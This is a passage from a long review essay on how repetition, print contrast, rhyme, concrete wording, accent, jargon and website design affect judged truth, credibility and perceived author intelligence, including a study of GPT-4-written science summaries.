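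The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data better, but Shechter and Klauer argue in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) that the comparison was unfair. The original knowledge-first model could not separate ease (F) from guessing (G), because different combinations of the two gave identical predictions. It also assumed that people use their knowledge equally well on true and false statements. A true statement closely resembles the fact stored in memory, which helps people retrieve it. To reject a false statement, people have to find a fact that doesn't match and notice the conflict. When Shechter and Klauer merged ease and guessing into one baseline and allowed knowledge to work less well on false statements, the two models explained the existing data about equally well.

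They then ran two preregistered experiments with 324 participants in total. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and highly implausible falsehoods. The effect of repetition was *d* = 0.37 for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the fluency-first model did not, even after the researchers let repetition have a different effect on how easy implausible statements were to process.

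In the second experiment, 126 German students read either a helpful cue or an irrelevant fact before each statement. For example, the helpful cue for "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine" was "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not". The helpful cues made students much better at telling true statements from false ones. They did not detectably reduce the effect of repetition, although the knowledge-first model implies that better access to knowledge should reduce it. Shechter and Klauer still favour that model because it fitted the data better than its rival, but its predictions differed from the data by more than chance would readily explain (*p* = 0.001).

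The case for knowledge coming first therefore depends mostly on the first experiment's results for claims that hardly anyone would believe. For facts that people half remember, neither model has a clear advantage. The 2015 study counted a falsehood as known if 60% of people in an earlier test had answered correctly, so many participants may not have known the answer. Repetition made even the implausible statements seem slightly more true, so knowledge seems to limit the effect without always removing it.

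### Ease or coherent links in memory

According to Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory, a statement seems true if the things it refers to are stored in memory and linked coherently. Someone who reads "The zipper was invented in Norway" may know about zippers and about Norway but have no connection between them. Reading the sentence creates one, so the claim seems more plausible when it is repeated.

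The fluency account and referential theory are partly compatible. As Hassan and Barber present referential theory, stronger links make a statement easier to process, and that ease makes it seem true. The accounts conflict only if coherent links can raise belief independently of ease, or if ease can raise belief when no new links have formed.

Several well-established results fit both accounts. Both predict that each additional repetition will raise judged truth by less than the one before. Both also allow paraphrases to raise judged truth, because a paraphrase preserves the meaning. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between paraphrases and exact repetition.

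Ye and colleagues cite Udry and Barber, who argue that repetition doesn't increase belief in a statement that contradicts an earlier one, even when the two share their main elements. For example, someone might read that one animal is faster than another and later read the reverse. The animals' names are familiar the second time and should be easier to process, so the lack of any increase in belief counts against accounts in which familiar words are enough to make a statement seem true. A defender of the fluency account could reply that the contradiction itself makes the second statement harder to understand.

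Clear print allows the opposite test, because it makes a statement easier to read without linking anything in memory. If strong contrast between text and background raises judged truth, ease must have some effect of its own. Vogel and colleagues found a contrast effect, but it was small, and Aktepe and Heck could not reproduce the effect of contrast. Unkelbach's training experiments are stronger evidence for ease. People who learned to distrust statements in strong contrast also came to distrust repeated statements, which coherent links alone would not predict, but Silva and colleagues found no such transfer from contrast to repetition.

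Repetition has a smaller effect on implausible falsehoods. This fits referential theory, since repeating a claim should do little to make it seem true if its parts clash with what a person already knows, but it fits the knowledge-first model equally well. The evidence so far best supports the view that a claim's meaning affects how true it seems, and that ease of processing may have an additional effect.

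### Why repetition is not a pure test of ease

Researchers would have to change ease alone to isolate its effect, and repetition changes more than ease even if referential theory is wrong. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (Stump, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence until it reaches the threshold for one answer or the other. The model uses people's answers and response times to estimate how fast the evidence builds up, whether people lean towards one answer from the start, and how long they spend on everything else, such as reading and pressing a key.

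In their first experiment, with 75 people, repetition shortened the time participants took over the other steps, sped up their gathering of evidence for "true" and made them lean towards "true" from the outset. These effects were weaker after a week than after ten minutes. In a second experiment, 81 people reread questions from earlier in the study and then judged one-word answers to them. They read the repeated questions faster and still leaned towards "true", but evidence no longer built up faster once the answer appeared. When the researchers included the reading time, evidence again built up faster, which suggests that people had begun to weigh the matter while reading the question.

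Faster reading is close to what psychologists call perceptual fluency, and a faster build-up of evidence could reflect conceptual fluency or stronger links in memory. The lean towards "true" is harder to classify because it might come from a feeling of ease or from a habit of answering "true" to anything familiar.

Repetition can also change what people think they knew all along. *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (2024) describes four preregistered experiments in which 773 people said whether they had known trivia statements before taking part. If repetition leads someone to mistake a claim from ten minutes ago for old knowledge, they have a reason to believe it that has little to do with how easily it reads and that a clean typeface wouldn't provide. The *g* of 0.37 includes all of repetition's effects, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of clear print or tidy layout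 alone.

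## Clear print, rhyme, concrete wording and accent as cues to truth

Researchers can make a statement easier to process without repeating it, for instance by printing it in a stronger colour or making it rhyme. If people then believe it more, the reason can't be that they remember seeing it before. These experiments therefore test the effect of ease on belief more directly than repetition experiments do, although each has its own complications.

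### Colour and typeface

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Sixteen named well-known cities and sixteen named obscure ones, and half of the statements were false. Some appeared in highly visible blue or red, and others in moderately visible green, yellow or light blue. The students judged the moderately visible statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true significantly more often than chance. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement feel easier to process is likely to make it seem truer.

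That is a broad conclusion to draw from a small effect. Silva and colleagues give its size as *d* = 0.13, about a third of the 0.37 estimated for repetition. The red and blue differed in hue as well as visibility, so the hues themselves may have contributed. Later researchers avoided this problem by using a strong and a pale version of the same colour.

The evidence on typeface is thinner than reviews of the field suggest. Parks and Toth (2006), in *Fluency, Familiarity, Aging, and the Illusion of Truth*, asked young and older adults to rate claims about companies and products, and varied how easy the lettering was to read. Vogel and colleagues cite it as evidence that statements in legible fonts seem truer. But according to Silva and colleagues, the effect of *d* = 0.12 was an interaction, meaning that the lettering's influence depended on another factor in the experiment. The main effects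 were not significant.

Parks and Toth found that the more familiar a claim seemed, the truer people rated it. This fits the idea that people mistake ease for familiarity and familiarity for truth. But it doesn't show that the lettering made the claims seem familiar, since people may have found some claims both familiar and believable however they were printed.

Much larger contrast effects appear only after training. In one of Unkelbach's training experiments, they ranged from *d* = 1.09 to 1.65, but these effects don't measure how much clear print sways untrained people.

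### Sudden changes in contrast

In 2008, Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke found an effect of *d* = 0.51, four times as large as the original one, by varying the contrast of the statements that came before each test statement. Participants saw a series of statements in either high or low contrast, followed by one in the same contrast or the other (Wänke and Hansen, *Relative Processing Fluency*, 2015). High-contrast statements seemed truer than low-contrast ones only if the contrast had just changed.

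Wänke and Hansen argue that a change in ease affects how much weight people give the feeling of ease rather than how strong it is. They base this partly on an experiment in which participants had to think of either two or eight arguments for internet voting. Four earlier tasks had become steadily harder or steadily easier, which led participants to expect that this fifth task would be hard or easy. Those who thought of two arguments were more favourable to internet voting than those who thought of eight, but only when the difficulty of the task surprised them. Participants reported about the same ease whether or not they had expected it.

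If this is right, many experiments that seemed to test how easy something is to process may have tested a change in that ease. Wänke and Hansen point out that a hard-to-read font is also harder to read than people expect when they start a text.

Aktepe and Heck tried to reproduce the effect of a change in contrast, and also varied how many statements in a row had the same contrast. Neither the contrast nor a change in it affected judged truth in either of their online studies. Because participants' own screens might have displayed the colours badly, Aktepe and Heck included a colour calibration step in one condition. People also read the high-contrast statements faster, which counts against poor display as an explanation for the results.

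Running the studies online doesn't explain the null result either, because Vogel and colleagues also recruited and tested people online and found an effect of contrast. A defender of the original finding could argue that faster reading shows only objective fluency, and that participants may not have felt any difference. But that would limit the theory considerably, because text could then be measurably easier to read without becoming more believable.

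According to Vogel and colleagues, Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom also found that people who had read "Othello was the last opera of Verdi" responded faster to "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi" but found it less believable. Vogel and colleagues reply that response times include both the time needed to see a sentence and the time needed to understand it, and that only ease of understanding should much affect whether people judge it true. The same reply would explain why Aktepe and Heck's participants read faster without believing more.

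### Ease of seeing and ease of understanding

Earlier research on memory gave reason to doubt that all kinds of ease work alike. In Bruce Whittlesea's 1993 experiments, people saw a list of words and then judged whether a new word was related in meaning to any of them. They were more likely to say yes if the new word came at the end of a sentence that made it predictable, such as "The stormy seas tossed the boat". Showing the word more clearly had no such effect unless Whittlesea told people that its appearance was relevant.

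Lanska, Olds and Westerman (2014) found a similar division. When people had to recognise the exact words they had studied, a brief flash of the same word just beforehand influenced their answers more than a predictable context did, but the context had more influence when they had to recognise synonyms of those words.

Silva and colleagues asked this question about judgments of truth. In their first experiment, 45 students judged 60 easy statements, such as "February is the first month of the year", and learned after each one whether they were right. One group saw all the false statements in strong contrast and all the true ones in pale text. The other group had already seen all the false statements earlier in the session, while all the true ones were new.

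The students then judged obscure statements without feedback. Those who had trained with contrast accepted 46% of the high-contrast statements and 51% of the low-contrast ones. Those who had trained with repetition still accepted more of the repeated statements (62%) than of the new ones (54%), even though they had just seen 30 repeated falsehoods.

In the second experiment, every student trained with contrast, and the obscure statements then varied in both contrast and repetition. The 21 students who had learned that high contrast meant a statement was false accepted 62% of high-contrast statements and 69% of pale ones, but 74% of repeated statements and 57% of new ones. Repetition affected them more than it affected the students who had learned the normal link between contrast and truth.

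Unkelbach had found that training with print contrast did carry over to repetition. But he varied only repetition in the final test, and Silva and colleagues suggest that people confuse two sources of processing ease when they cannot compare them.

These results are hard to reconcile with the uniformity thesis, the claim that ease has the same influence however it arises. If contrast and repetition produced one indistinguishable feeling, people couldn't have used it in opposite ways within a single task. However, the students may have learned the rule "pale means true" and applied it by looking at the colour, without consulting any feeling of ease, which would be compatible with the thesis. Silva and colleagues used different hues in training and in the test, but the students could still have seen which statements were pale.

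Vogel and colleagues, who did not train their participants, found that familiar content raised truth ratings more than strong contrast did, while contrast had much more influence on how pretty a statement looked. Back-calculated from the reported standard errors, the effect of contrast on judged truth was roughly *d* = 0.13 in the first experiment and 0.36 in the second, compared with about 0.5 and 1.1 for familiar content.

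They suggest that contrast may have more influence when people have no better cue, as in the earlier experiments that varied contrast alone. That is plausible, but the effect sizes don't support it. Reber and Schwarz varied only colour and found an effect no larger than either of these, although their pale colours were probably easier to read.

In comments published with the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, a referee objected to drawing general conclusions about types of fluency from such comparisons. Repetition may have a larger effect than contrast only because researchers chose a strong form of repetition and a weak form of contrast. To compare the types fairly, researchers would first have to adjust both so that they felt equally easy.

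Vogel and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that a weak manipulation should have had a weak effect on both judgments, whereas contrast had a large effect on prettiness. But pale text may simply look ugly, as noted earlier, so the objection stands. The uniformity thesis could still be true of equal feelings of ease, but it poorly predicts the effects of actual changes to a text, because the same change can strongly affect one judgment and hardly affect another.

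These findings suggest that formatting changes which only make a page easier to see will improve opinions of its appearance much more than belief in its content. The effect of headings and lists is harder to predict, because they change how a page looks but can also make its meaning easier to grasp by showing how its ideas fit together. Vogel and colleagues expect many changes outside the laboratory to affect both ease of seeing and ease of understanding, but they did not test any such changes.

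The pale text in these experiments was also fainter than most text people read. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a standard for making websites readable, use a contrast scale from 1 (text the same colour as its background) to 21 (black on white), and the recommended minimum for ordinary text is 4.5. Vogel and colleagues used values below 1.5 for low contrast and above 4.5 for high contrast. By the same formula, the contrast of Silva and colleagues' blue text works out at about 1.3 in its pale version and 4.2 in its strong version. The modest effects on judged truth therefore come from comparing barely legible text with fairly normal text, and making an already legible page clearer would probably have less effect.

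### Rhyme

Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh (2000) asked people to rate how accurately unfamiliar sayings described human behaviour. Some read a rhyming original, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", and others read a version with the same meaning but no rhyme, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". People rated the rhyming sayings as more accurate.

Ease of processing is a reasonable explanation for why rhyming sayings seem truer, because rhyme helps people anticipate and find words. David Rapp and Arthur Samuel (2002) found that people completed sentences faster after a rhyming word. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh also proposed the Keats heuristic, named after the poet's line "Beauty is truth, truth beauty", by which people take the beauty of a saying as a sign that it is true. Readers may also associate rhyme with proverbs and suppose that a rhyming saying has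 proved reliable over time.

Replacing a rhyming word usually changes more than the sound. "Reveals" is a more natural opposite of "conceals" than "unmasks" is, so the original makes a neater point even for a reader who doesn't notice the rhyme.

Later studies have mostly extended the idea to new material. Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues (2022) found that people also judged statements more accurate when the second half reversed the order of the first, as in Keats's "Beauty is truth, truth beauty". Since this pattern doesn't need rhyme, the result suggests that a pleasing form can be enough to make a statement seem more accurate, but it doesn't show whether this happens because the form is easy to process or because it is beautiful.

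Petra Filkuková and Sven Hroar Klempe (2013) found no significant difference in credibility between rhyming and non-rhyming advertising slogans when their questions focused on the slogans' content. Readers of slogans, unlike readers of sayings, know someone is trying to sell them something, so this result limits how far the original finding about sayings extends but doesn't contradict it.

Also, the original experiment asked whether alcohol reveals what sobriety conceals, which no one can look up the way they can look up where Osorno is. Readers who call the saying accurate may partly mean that it is well put.

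### Concrete wording

Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported in 2010 that people were more likely to believe a trivia statement when it was worded concretely. "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" seemed truer than "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens", although both are false. The explanation is that a verb such as "wrote" calls up a vivid picture of an event that someone could check, while "is by" does not. Vividness may make a statement easier to process, but it could also make it more convincing directly, so concrete wording is a less direct test of the effect of fluency than print colour is.

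Each participant in that study rated both concrete and abstract statements. For this design, researchers often report a version of *d* called dz, which uses the differences within each person:

dz = average difference between a person's two ratings / standard deviation of that difference across people

Hansen and Wänke's first experiment had a dz of 0.48, but with only 46 participants the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.19 to 0.78. Their second experiment had a dz of 0.29.

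Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the first experiment as a Registered Report. In this format, a journal reviews the plan and agrees in principle to publish the results before the researchers collect data, so a null result is as likely to be published as a positive one. They tested about five times as many people as the original study did, in Britain and the United States, once on paper and once online.

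| | People analysed | Concrete statements | Abstract statements | dz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 46 | – | – | 0.48 |
| Replication on paper | 246 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.08 |
| Replication online | 220 | 3.66 | 3.63 | 0.11 |

The gap in truth ratings was 0.03 points on a six-point scale in both replications, and neither result was significant. Both times, the researchers could also reject an effect as large as 0.228, which is less than half the original estimate. Combining the two replications gives a dz of about 0.09, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.18. Concrete wording may therefore have an effect, but one too small to matter much to someone writing a leaflet.

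The replication followed the original study closely enough to be hard to dismiss. Hansen advised on the plan and checked the translations from German. Raters who didn't know the hypothesis scored the concrete versions at 1.67 and the abstract ones at 3.27 on a scale from 1 (most concrete) to 4 (most abstract), so the difference in wording survived translation. The researchers also excluded any statement that a participant said they already knew, since knowledge could have hidden an effect of wording.

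Hansen had suggested that statements about Switzerland might seem remote to British and American readers and so weaken the effect of concrete wording. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons therefore wrote local replacements, such as one about surveillance cameras in London instead of one about bridges in Hamburg. Among participants who answered on paper, the advantage of concrete wording was 0.06 points for local statements and 0.02 for remote ones. Among those who answered online, it was 0.05 and 0.06. The difference between local and remote statements was not significant in either group.

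### Foreign accent

Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar (2010) played people recordings of trivia statements such as "Ants don't sleep". Listeners judged the statements less true when the speaker had a foreign accent. Accented speech takes more effort to understand, so Hassan and Barber cite this result as evidence that ease of processing can create an illusion of truth without repetition.

Prejudice against foreigners would produce the same result. To make this explanation less likely, Lev-Ari and Keysar told listeners that the speakers were only reading out statements that a native speaker had provided, so the speakers' own knowledge should not have mattered. But listeners may distrust an accent out of habit despite this instruction, just as people can respond to pale print while knowing that the colour is irrelevant.

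Later results conflict. In *Foreign Accent Does Not Influence Cognitive Judgments* (2013), André Souza and Arthur Markman found no effect. But Katarzyna Boduch-Grabka and Shiri Lev-Ari (2021) found that people were more willing to believe accented speakers after listening to the accent for some time. Practice makes an accent easier to follow, so this result favours an explanation based on ease, although hearing more from foreign speakers might also make listeners less prejudiced.

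### Original effects and later results

The effect sizes below are not all strictly comparable, because researchers calculated them in different ways.

| Cue | Original effect on judged truth | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong colour contrast | *d* = 0.13 (Reber and Schwarz) | *d* of about 0.13 and 0.36 (Vogel and colleagues); no effect in two studies (Aktepe and Heck) |
| Sudden change in contrast | *d* = 0.51 (Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke) | No effect in two studies (Aktepe and Heck) |
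| Legible lettering | *d* = 0.12 for an interaction, with no significant main effect (Parks and Toth) | No clear original effect to replicate |
| Rhyme | Rhyming sayings seemed more accurate (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh) | No significant difference for advertising slogans when questions focused on content (Filkuková and Klempe) |
| Concrete wording | dz = 0.48 (Hansen and Wänke) | dz = 0.08 and 0.11, neither significant (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons) |
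| Foreign accent | Accented statements seemed less true (Lev-Ari and Keysar) | No effect (Souza and Markman); more belief after practice with the accent (Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari) |

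## Simple and complex wording and the judged intelligence of authors

Readers use a text to judge its author as well as its claims, and many writers hope long words will impress readers. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) surveyed 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86% said they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. The strategy is plausible, because James Pennebaker and Laura King had found that students who used more long words in class assignments also had higher SAT scores and exam grades. But long words make a text harder to read, and Oppenheimer suspected that readers judge the author less intelligent as a result.

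### Long words, awkward sentences and an odd font

Oppenheimer began with excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English literature. He made a highly complex version of each by replacing every noun, verb and adjective he could with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and a moderately complex version by replacing every third one. Each student read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence in the decision. The more words Oppenheimer had replaced, the less willing students were to admit the applicant.

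The replacements also made the essays worse. In one essay, "know literature well" became "recognize literature satisfactorily", "fellow students" became "associate scholars", and "I hope to go through" became "I anticipate to go through", which isn't grammatical. Students may have rejected these applicants because their English was bad, rather than because their essays were hard to read.

Oppenheimer recognised the problem and next used two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Students thought the author more intelligent when they read the simpler translation, whether or not they knew that Descartes had written it. But the words in the harder translation are slightly shorter, averaging about 4.3 letters compared with 4.6 in the simpler one. It is hard to read because of phrases such as "against what were to be cautioned and what were to be done". Oppenheimer concedes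 that one translator may simply have been more skilful.

Oppenheimer's third experiment more directly addressed the objection that replacing words by a mechanical rule spoils a text. If it does, replacing long words with short ones should spoil a text too. He chose the abstract with the highest proportion of long words from 25 sociology dissertation abstracts and replaced as many of those words as he could with shorter ones, changing "institutional development" to "societal advance", for example. The simplified text was slightly odd, but students rated its author as more intelligent than the original's. This is the paper's best evidence that long words themselves make an author seem less intelligent, although it comes from a single, deliberately extreme abstract.

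In the fourth experiment, he kept the wording the same and printed an admission essay in either Times New Roman or an italic decorative font called Juice. He used the same font for the instructions so that students would attribute the font to the experimenter and not the applicant, and the five students he interviewed afterwards did so. He did not report checking whether the decorative font was harder to read.

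The ratings in the first row below run from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident admission). The other rows show ratings of the author's intelligence on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Harder version | People | Easier version's rating | Harder version's rating | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays with the longest synonyms | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 | 0.09 |
| Harder translation, author named as Descartes | 39 in both Descartes conditions | 6.5 | 5.6 | 0.06 for both conditions |
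| Harder translation, author unnamed | | 4.7 | 4.0 | |
| Dissertation abstract with its original long words | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 0.05 |
| Essay in the decorative font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.10 |

Oppenheimer reported all of these effects as significant at the 0.05 level. The *p*-values in the table, recalculated from his statistics, are higher because they allow for a difference in either direction, as is standard. For the font, he said he had counted only differences in the direction he predicted, which halves the *p*-value. The 0.46-point gap between the fonts has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 1.0. The evidence from the first experiment is somewhat stronger when analysed as a trend across all three versions (*p* = 0.04).

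Four results this close to the threshold are also a warning sign. Even if the true effects were as large as the observed ones, all four experiments would pass Oppenheimer's more lenient test only about one time in eight. He may have been lucky, but the same pattern would appear if weaker results had gone unpublished.

The evidence that difficulty caused the lower ratings is also mixed. In the first three experiments, Oppenheimer tested whether students' ratings of difficulty could account for the link between wording and their opinion of the author. The result was significant only in the first experiment.

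No direct replication of these experiments appears to have been published. One project tried to replicate a different fluency experiment, from Alter and Oppenheimer's *Effects of Fluency on Psychological Distance and Mental Construal* (2008), and found no significant effect. That result is a reason for caution about fluency research in general, but the project didn't test whether long words make authors seem less intelligent.

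### Technical terms and whether definitions help

Jargon, the technical vocabulary of a particular group, often has a purpose, unlike the long words in Oppenheimer's essays. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, tested its effects on 650 American adults, who read paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph. In an example from Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020), the surgical robot worked through "motion scaling and tremor reduction" in the jargon version, and through programming that made its movements "more precise and less shaky" in the other.

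Jargon lowered the average rating of ease from 5.27 to 4.57 on a seven-point scale, a *d* of about 0.7. People who found the text harder also resisted its message more, and those who resisted more saw greater risks in the technologies and supported them less. The estimated effect of jargon on support, through difficulty and resistance, was only 0.08 points out of seven. Bullock and colleagues call the effect on support large because their model explained 21% of the variation in support, but that figure includes everything in the model, such as how much people resisted the message.

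The same participants also answered questions about themselves. Hillary Shulman and her colleagues report in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* that jargon made people identify less with the science community, and that weaker identification was associated with less interest in science and less confidence that they understood it. Shulman's explanation is that readers take difficult words as a sign that they don't belong.

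If so, defining the words may not help. Some participants could move the mouse over an underlined term to see a definition, which used the same wording as the plain version. These participants did not find the text any easier, but those who didn't open the definitions were reading the same jargon as people without access to them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against explaining a term in the sentence where it first appears. The definitions did make some difference, since support for the technologies was 0.22 points higher among people who had access to them.

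Jargon may also make a message more credible in one way and less credible in another. Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don’t dumb it down*, gave 393 people information about COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy, with or without jargon. Jargon made the flood and policy texts harder to read but had no detectable effect on the difficulty of the COVID-19 text. The researchers attribute this difference to motivation, because people badly wanted to understand the virus in late March 2020. People may also have already learned the vocabulary from the news.

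In the policy condition, the added difficulty lowered the message's credibility by an estimated 0.22 points on a seven-point scale. But when Shulman and Bullock compared people who had found the texts equally easy, those who had read jargon rated the message 0.35 points more credible. Together, these estimates imply that jargon increased credibility by about 0.13 points even for the policy text. The 0.35-point advantage is less certain than a simple comparison of randomly assigned groups, because people who find jargon easy may differ from those who don't. The model also assumes that the advantage was the same for all three topics. Still, the result doesn't support a general rule that jargon reduces a writer's credibility.

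### AI-written summaries of scientific papers

The journal *PNAS* asks scientists to submit a short statement for non-specialists with their abstracts. David Markowitz compared 34,584 of these statements with the abstracts and found the statements only slightly simpler. He then had the language model GPT-4 write statements from a sample of abstracts, and these were simpler than the scientists' (*d* = 0.58).

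In two experiments reported in *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) showed people statements written by GPT-4 and by scientists. Participants used a 1-to-7 scale to rate the scientist who had supposedly written each statement.

| Quality rated | First experiment (274 people): GPT-4 | Scientists | Second experiment (250 people): GPT-4 | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 5.00 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 5.24 |
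| Credibility | 4.72 | 4.47 | 4.81 | 4.73 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.70 | 4.42 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

The simpler statements made their authors seem less intelligent in both experiments, the opposite of what Oppenheimer found. They made their authors seem significantly more credible and trustworthy only in the first experiment. That experiment used the five pairs that differed most in how many common words they contained, while the second used twenty pairs, so the average contrast in wording was probably weaker in the second.

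Markowitz's experiments were larger than Oppenheimer's and preregistered, and the result for intelligence appeared twice. But the differences were under 0.2 points, and the two sets of statements differed in more than simplicity. GPT-4 was given only the abstract, and its versions may lack details that made the scientists' versions sound more learned.

In the second experiment, people also seemed to understand the research better after reading GPT-4's version. Participants summarised the research in their own words, and GPT-4 itself and a related model, GPT-4o, scored the summaries for accuracy. The average score was 0.92 for people who had read GPT-4's version and 0.72 for those who had read the scientists' version. The first group also did better on a multiple-choice question, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.11), so the evidence for better understanding depends mainly on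 the language models' scoring.

### When obscurity impresses

Part of the disagreement may come from asking readers different questions. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments, with 6,698 people, that asked separately how satisfying and how comprehensible an explanation was. One explanation of why some sweets give off light when crushed was circular: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves.

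Adding jargon raised average satisfaction with circular explanations from 2.81 to about 3.5, still below the 4.40 average for complete explanations without jargon. Complete explanations described each step from cause to effect, and adding jargon did not make them more satisfying. Replacing their plain words with jargon lowered satisfaction by 0.39 points and comprehensibility by 0.83.

Cruz and Lombrozo argue that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that unfamiliar jargon fills it. Participants reported fewer gaps when jargon was present, even when the researchers had invented the words, for example by changing "hydrolysis" to "dryholysis". After participants tried to explain the phenomenon themselves, their satisfaction with the jargon version fell by 0.42 points, presumably because they had discovered that the term didn't help them explain anything.

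Earlier researchers had found similar effects. According to Cruz and Lombrozo, people often found explanations more satisfying when they contained language from neuroscience, and language from mathematics and other sciences could have the same effect. Adding this language helped poor or circular explanations most.

Jargon also made the source seem more expert, in both circular and complete explanations. This may be why Markowitz's readers thought the writers of the harder statements were more intelligent. But *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* reports, from a survey of 1,192 people, that avoiding jargon improved opinions of the author's integrity and benevolence.

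Pseudo-profound statements, which are meaningless but designed to sound deep, provide less direct evidence. People who rate them as more profound tend to think less analytically and are more likely to believe in things such as the paranormal, according to *Openness/Intellect and Susceptibility to Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2019). Such findings help identify who is impressed by these statements. To show that the obscure wording impresses them, researchers would have to compare the statements with plain versions of the same ideas, which is difficult because the originals don't mean anything.

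### What might decide which effect wins

A reader's expertise should matter, because technical terms are easy to read for people who use them every day. Oppenheimer suggests that specialists might even take a lack of jargon as a sign that the author is an outsider. Physics Today's *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM, study suggests* also notes that jargon can make ideas more credible among professionals. But Oppenheimer tested students, and the jargon experiments described here tested the general public, so their results can't show how specialists would react.

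Readers may also expect some kinds of writing to be difficult. According to the essay *Academic jibberish*, Nell asked students, librarians and literature lecturers in 1988 to rate the literary merit of various passages. All three groups gave higher ratings to passages with longer words and sentences. The passages presumably differed in quality too, so difficulty may not have caused the higher ratings. Oppenheimer's third experiment also suggests that expecting difficulty isn't enough to make readers favour it. Readers surely expect a dissertation to be difficult, yet they thought its author more intelligent when the abstract was easier to read.

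The effect may also depend on whether readers blame the author or the subject for the difficulty. People normally assume that a writer is being as clear as the subject allows, so a difficult text can suggest difficult ideas and a clever author. That inference is plausible for a summary of research on gene expression, but much less so for an applicant who wants to "recognize literature satisfactorily", where the writing is the only obvious cause of the difficulty. When Oppenheimer gave students a faded printout, the difficulty had an obvious cause unrelated to the author, and it did not lower their opinion of the author.

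This explanation fits most of the results, but it was proposed after them, and none of these researchers varied whom or what readers blamed for difficult wording. A study could do this by giving all readers the same hard text, then telling half of them that specialists find the subject difficult and the other half that specialists find the author's writing unclear. If readers' judgments depend on what they blame, the first group should rate the author as more intelligent than the second group does.

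## Visual design and the credibility of websites

Visitors to a website see its layout, colours and pictures before they have read much of it. In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002) studied how much these features affect trust. They asked 2,684 people to look at two live websites on the same subject, choose the more credible one and, if they wished, comment on each. The study covered 100 sites in ten categories, such as health, news and travel. Most participants heard about the study from charities, which received $5 for each person who completed it.

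The researchers sorted the 2,440 comments by topic, and a comment could count under more than one. The most common topic was "design look" (layout, typography, images and colour), which came up in 46.1% of comments. One man admitted he first noticed that one site was a soothing green, "sort of like money", and the other a jarring purple. The site's organisation came up in 28.5% of comments and the scope of its information in 25.1%, but the accuracy of that information came up in only 14.3%.

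Design came up most often for finance sites (54.6%), search engines (52.6%) and travel sites (50.5%). It came up less often for health (41.8%), news (39.6%), nonprofit (39.4%) and review sites (38.1%).

Only 3.6% of comments concerned readability, and 3.7% concerned the clarity of the information. Many of the comments on organisation were about how easily people could find things, which is closer to processing fluency. Participants may also have found some pages easy to process without saying so. But the 46.1% figure is mostly about appearance, and a page can look attractive without being easy to read.

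### How experts judged the same sites

In a companion study, *Experts vs. Online Consumers* (2002), Stanford, Tauber and colleagues asked eight health experts and seven finance experts to judge the ten sites in their field. Design came up in only 7.6% of the health experts' comments and 16.4% of the finance experts'. The health experts most often mentioned the reputation of a site or its owner (43.9%), while the finance experts most often mentioned the scope of the information (40.3%) and the company's motives (35.8%).

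Consumers and experts gave very different reasons but ranked the sites in much the same order. The correlation calculated from their published rankings is about 0.86 for health and 0.82 for finance, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The clearest exception was ShareBuilder, an investment site that consumers placed third and experts joint seventh. One consumer liked its "smiling guy" and its organised look, while the experts objected that it encouraged frequent trading.

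The gap between ordinary users' reasons and experts' reasons may also be smaller when the users have something at stake. *Please advise*, a later study of people who were actually seeking health or financial advice, found that the signs they trusted resembled those that experts use.

### Why the comments do not measure the effect of design

InternetNews, in *Study: For Site Cred, Looks Matter*, quoted Fogg as saying "To look good is to be good" and calling this the primary test of a website's credibility. Participants' comments can't support that strong a claim, because they don't show how often design changed anyone's choice. One participant wrote that a site looked more professional than its rival but was probably also more biased. That comment counts towards the 46.1% of comments that mentioned design, even if the participant chose between the sites because of the bias.

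The figure also combines praise and criticism. Slick sites often drew complaints, including one that a site seemed to be made by a marketing team rather than by people who wanted to inform. People can also report only the reasons they are aware of. Someone who distrusts a site on a vague hunch may mention its colours because they are easy to describe. A tidy layout may also sway people without their realising it.

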